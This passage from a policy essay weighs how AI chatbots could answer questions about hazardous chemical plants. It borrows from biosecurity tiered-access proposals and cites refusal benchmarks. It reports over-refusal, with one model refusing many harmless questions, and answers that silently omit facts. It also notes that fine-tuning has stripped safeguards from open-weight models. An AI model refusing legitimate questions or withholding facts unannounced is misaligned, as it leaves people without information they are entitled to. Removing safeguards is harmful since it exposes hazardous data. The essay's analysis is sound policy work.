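That rule has to distinguish anger from a threat. The model should answer a user who writes that the plant has poisoned the creek and its managers belong in prison, because that user, though hostile, is the kind of person Congress had in mind in 1986. If a user describes wanting to damage the plant or hurt the people in it, the model should decline even to repeat a fact that is on the plant owner's website. Some remarks will fall in between, from people who don't mean them. For those, the model could explain how to stay safe in a release and leave the rest to the local committee. If the user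 made the threat last week in another conversation, though, perhaps only the company that runs the model can connect the two.

### How biologists would manage access

The researcher could get more if the developer knew who was asking. Biologists have worked on this problem because some AI tools that help design vaccines could also help somebody design a more dangerous virus.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts these tools into four risk levels. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. At the second, the developer checks the user's email address and affiliation. At the third, it confirms the user's identity, perhaps by video call, and looks for some link to science. At the fourth, it also checks the plans for a specific project. If the developer keeps the tool on its own servers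 and only lets people send it queries, the requirement at each of the upper three levels drops by one step, because the developer can monitor use and cut people off.

A model policy could copy this distinction between handing over information and answering questions from it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends trusted research environments for the most sensitive data, where approved scientists send their code to the data and receive only checked results. OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records in England.

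A chatbot could do something similar for facilities without having to approve users. If someone asked how many plants in a state stand within half a mile of a school, it could search the records and give the total without the list, much as the Chemical Safety Board did for fertilizer sites in Texas. But a count of one in a rural county identifies the plant, and a researcher can't check a total without seeing which plants were counted, which is a bigger worry when the total comes from a chatbot than from a federal investigator.

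Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five levels. They put the vast majority of biological data in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The next level adds access logs and limits on how much a user can fetch in a given time, and the levels above that add proof of identity, approval of each use and screening in advance. They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing then does the most good. A model policy should make the same exception for a plant that is on fire. If a neighbour asks what is in the smoke and how far it could reach, the model should pass on everything the emergency services have announced, including distances.

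Bloomfield and colleagues limit their rules to newly created data, which a government can protect before anyone copies it. The comparison with facilities fails because much of the data on them has been public for decades, and some of it exists in copies that no agency controls. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have pathogen data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". If the government applied that principle to facilities, it would have to close the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress deliberately opened to everyone.

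The proposals also differ from the right-to-know laws on who should have access. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) borrow from the identity checks that banks run on customers. A university, hospital or company would vouch for each person who uses a powerful biological tool, and would risk its own access if that person misused the tool. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people without an institution or cutting-edge research to use such tools independently, which is fair for software that could help design a pandemic virus. The 1986 Act takes nearly the opposite position, because the people it most needs to reach live near a plant and have no institution to vouch for them.

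The agencies' access controls would let an institution sponsor an outsider, which might be worth copying. A public library, a newspaper or an active local emergency planning committee (LEPC) could vouch for someone who needs an unusually large compilation of facility details. The AI company would then not have to verify a small-town volunteer's identity itself.

### What identity checks cost

When EPA and the Justice Department wrote the reading-room rules in 2000, they seem to have wanted to be able to identify a reader after an attack without keeping a convenient file on citizens who were curious about chemicals. EPA may keep the sign-in sheets for no more than three years, and federal reading rooms may not index them by name except as the Privacy Act allows. Local committees don't have to keep any record of who read what.

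A chatbot company already has searchable logs of what each account has asked. If it also verified users' names, the log of a reporter's questions would show which plants the newspaper was investigating before it published anything. A court order, a data breach or a curious employee could expose this information. The logs could also identify a worker who looked up their plant's accident history shortly before somebody complained to an inspector.

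Scientists have a similar fear. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said some researchers might not want to identify themselves in case their interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

Deleting the logs quickly would protect these people, but it would also remove much of the reason for checking identities. Feldman and colleagues want providers to track each user's activity over time and compare it with the user's declared purpose. Of the controls discussed here, only this one could detect someone who says she is planning for one county and then asks about facilities in forty, and it requires a long record. A large newspaper could reduce the exposure by giving its reporters one shared account, so that the log shows the paper's interest but not the reporter's name, though this wouldn't help freelancers.

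Feldman and colleagues also propose that providers share lists of people and institutions that have lost access. Such a list would stop a banned user from moving to a competitor, but a reporter whom one company flagged by mistake could lose access to several products at once. Feldman and colleagues require human review before a suspension but leave appeals and deadlines to each provider.

Bloomfield and colleagues take the better view, that access checks should have a guaranteed time limit and an appeal to a neutral body. They want both because the committees that control access to genetic data at the National Institutes of Health can take months and make some decisions that scientists find arbitrary. A reporter with a Friday deadline could not wait months for a check.

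Checks also exclude people. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over new or poor ones. Among people who ask about facilities, such tests would work against a freelancer without a press card, a tenant whose name isn't on any bill, or a neighbourhood group formed last month in response to a leak. They suggest flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to decide instead of software. Both cost money, as do hosting and legal work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a commentary from the University of Virginia, doubts that academic labs will bear such costs, because promotion committees reward open releases and mostly don't count running a managed service. An AI company has more money than an academic lab, but it may have even less reason to pay staff to vet volunteers.

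This is a reason not to require identity checks for ordinary questions. If a parent had to upload a passport to learn what the plant down the road stores, the chatbot would be little more accessible than the agencies' reading rooms, which few people visit. Checks make more sense for the few people who want site-by-site figures for a whole state or country, and who can usually wait a few days and find someone to vouch for them.

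### Models on the user's own computer

None of these checks on the user work when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. Feldman and colleagues accept this and conclude that developers must not release the tools they want to control. Training a model to decline doesn't solve the problem either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, reports that further training has already removed the protections from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents.

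*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly developers restrict their models. The team gave 52 models 398 biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Among the open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from China, refused 5.6 percent on average, and the team counted 379 of the questions as answered. Adding five more permissive models raised that total only to 388.

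A strict model protects little when people can ask a permissive one the same question. The scores somewhat overstate the danger, because Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would have worked. They also note that open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones.

Ranking hazardous facilities takes thousands of specific records, and a model is unlikely to have memorised enough of them accurately. By contrast, much of what makes an answer about a virus dangerous may be general knowledge that a model learned in training. To rank facilities, someone has to supply the files or connect the model to a search, so the agency that holds the records can still limit how much one person downloads, whichever model that person uses. Such limits are the only control that can reach users of open-weight models,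 and the government, rather than AI developers, would apply them. They don't help with collections that people have already copied in full.

### What to measure

A developer that adopts any of these controls should test their effects. *BioTIER* is a good example for part of this work because Marshall and colleagues tested for both kinds of mistake, using 398 questions that models should refuse and 144 that they should answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of the first group, the highest rate of any model, but answered only 76.3 percent of the second, the lowest rate. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions.

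The wrongful refusals clustered on harmless questions close to a dangerous subject. This is a problem for questions about facilities, because a parent and an attacker may want the same record, so nearly every legitimate question is close to a dangerous one.

A model can refuse more dangerous questions without handling harmless ones much worse, though. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its handling of harmless ones had barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5's refusals of dangerous questions had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. A developer, or a county that builds an emergency app on somebody else's model, therefore can't test once and rely on the result for a year.

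To measure how often a model wrongly refuses questions about facilities, testers would need a large set of legitimate questions from parents, buyers, reporters and planners, in several languages. If the model answered 300 of them without a refusal, testers could be about 95 percent confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 100. They should separately count answers that leave out information without saying so. *BioTIER* scores a partial answer as an answer, which is sensible when the concern is the release of dangerous information. But a parent who hears about two of a plant's three chemicals, and doesn't know that the model left one out, may be worse off than a parent who was refused and called the fire department.

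Harmful compilations need a different test from the one Marshall and colleagues used, which asked one question at a time and gave the models no tools. Somebody who wants a ranking would let the model search and might work through several steps. Testers could invent a state, with fictional plants and a mock records website, and have the model search it. They would then check how many sites the model named, whether it ordered them by possible harm, and whether its answers to several modest requests added up to the same list. A table of one county's accidents should not count as a failure, because if testers counted every long list as harmful, a developer could improve its score by making the model refuse reporters.

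Referrals are the easiest to neglect because the conversation ends before anyone knows whether they worked. To check them, a tester would have to follow the model's advice, contact the office it named, and note whether a record arrived and how long it took. If the model gives a correct contact 95 percent of the time, two-thirds of committees are active, and active committees send the record 80 percent of the time, about half of the people it refers get what they asked for. Only the share of active committees comes from a survey. The other half are in effect refused, even though the developer would have recorded a helpful answer.
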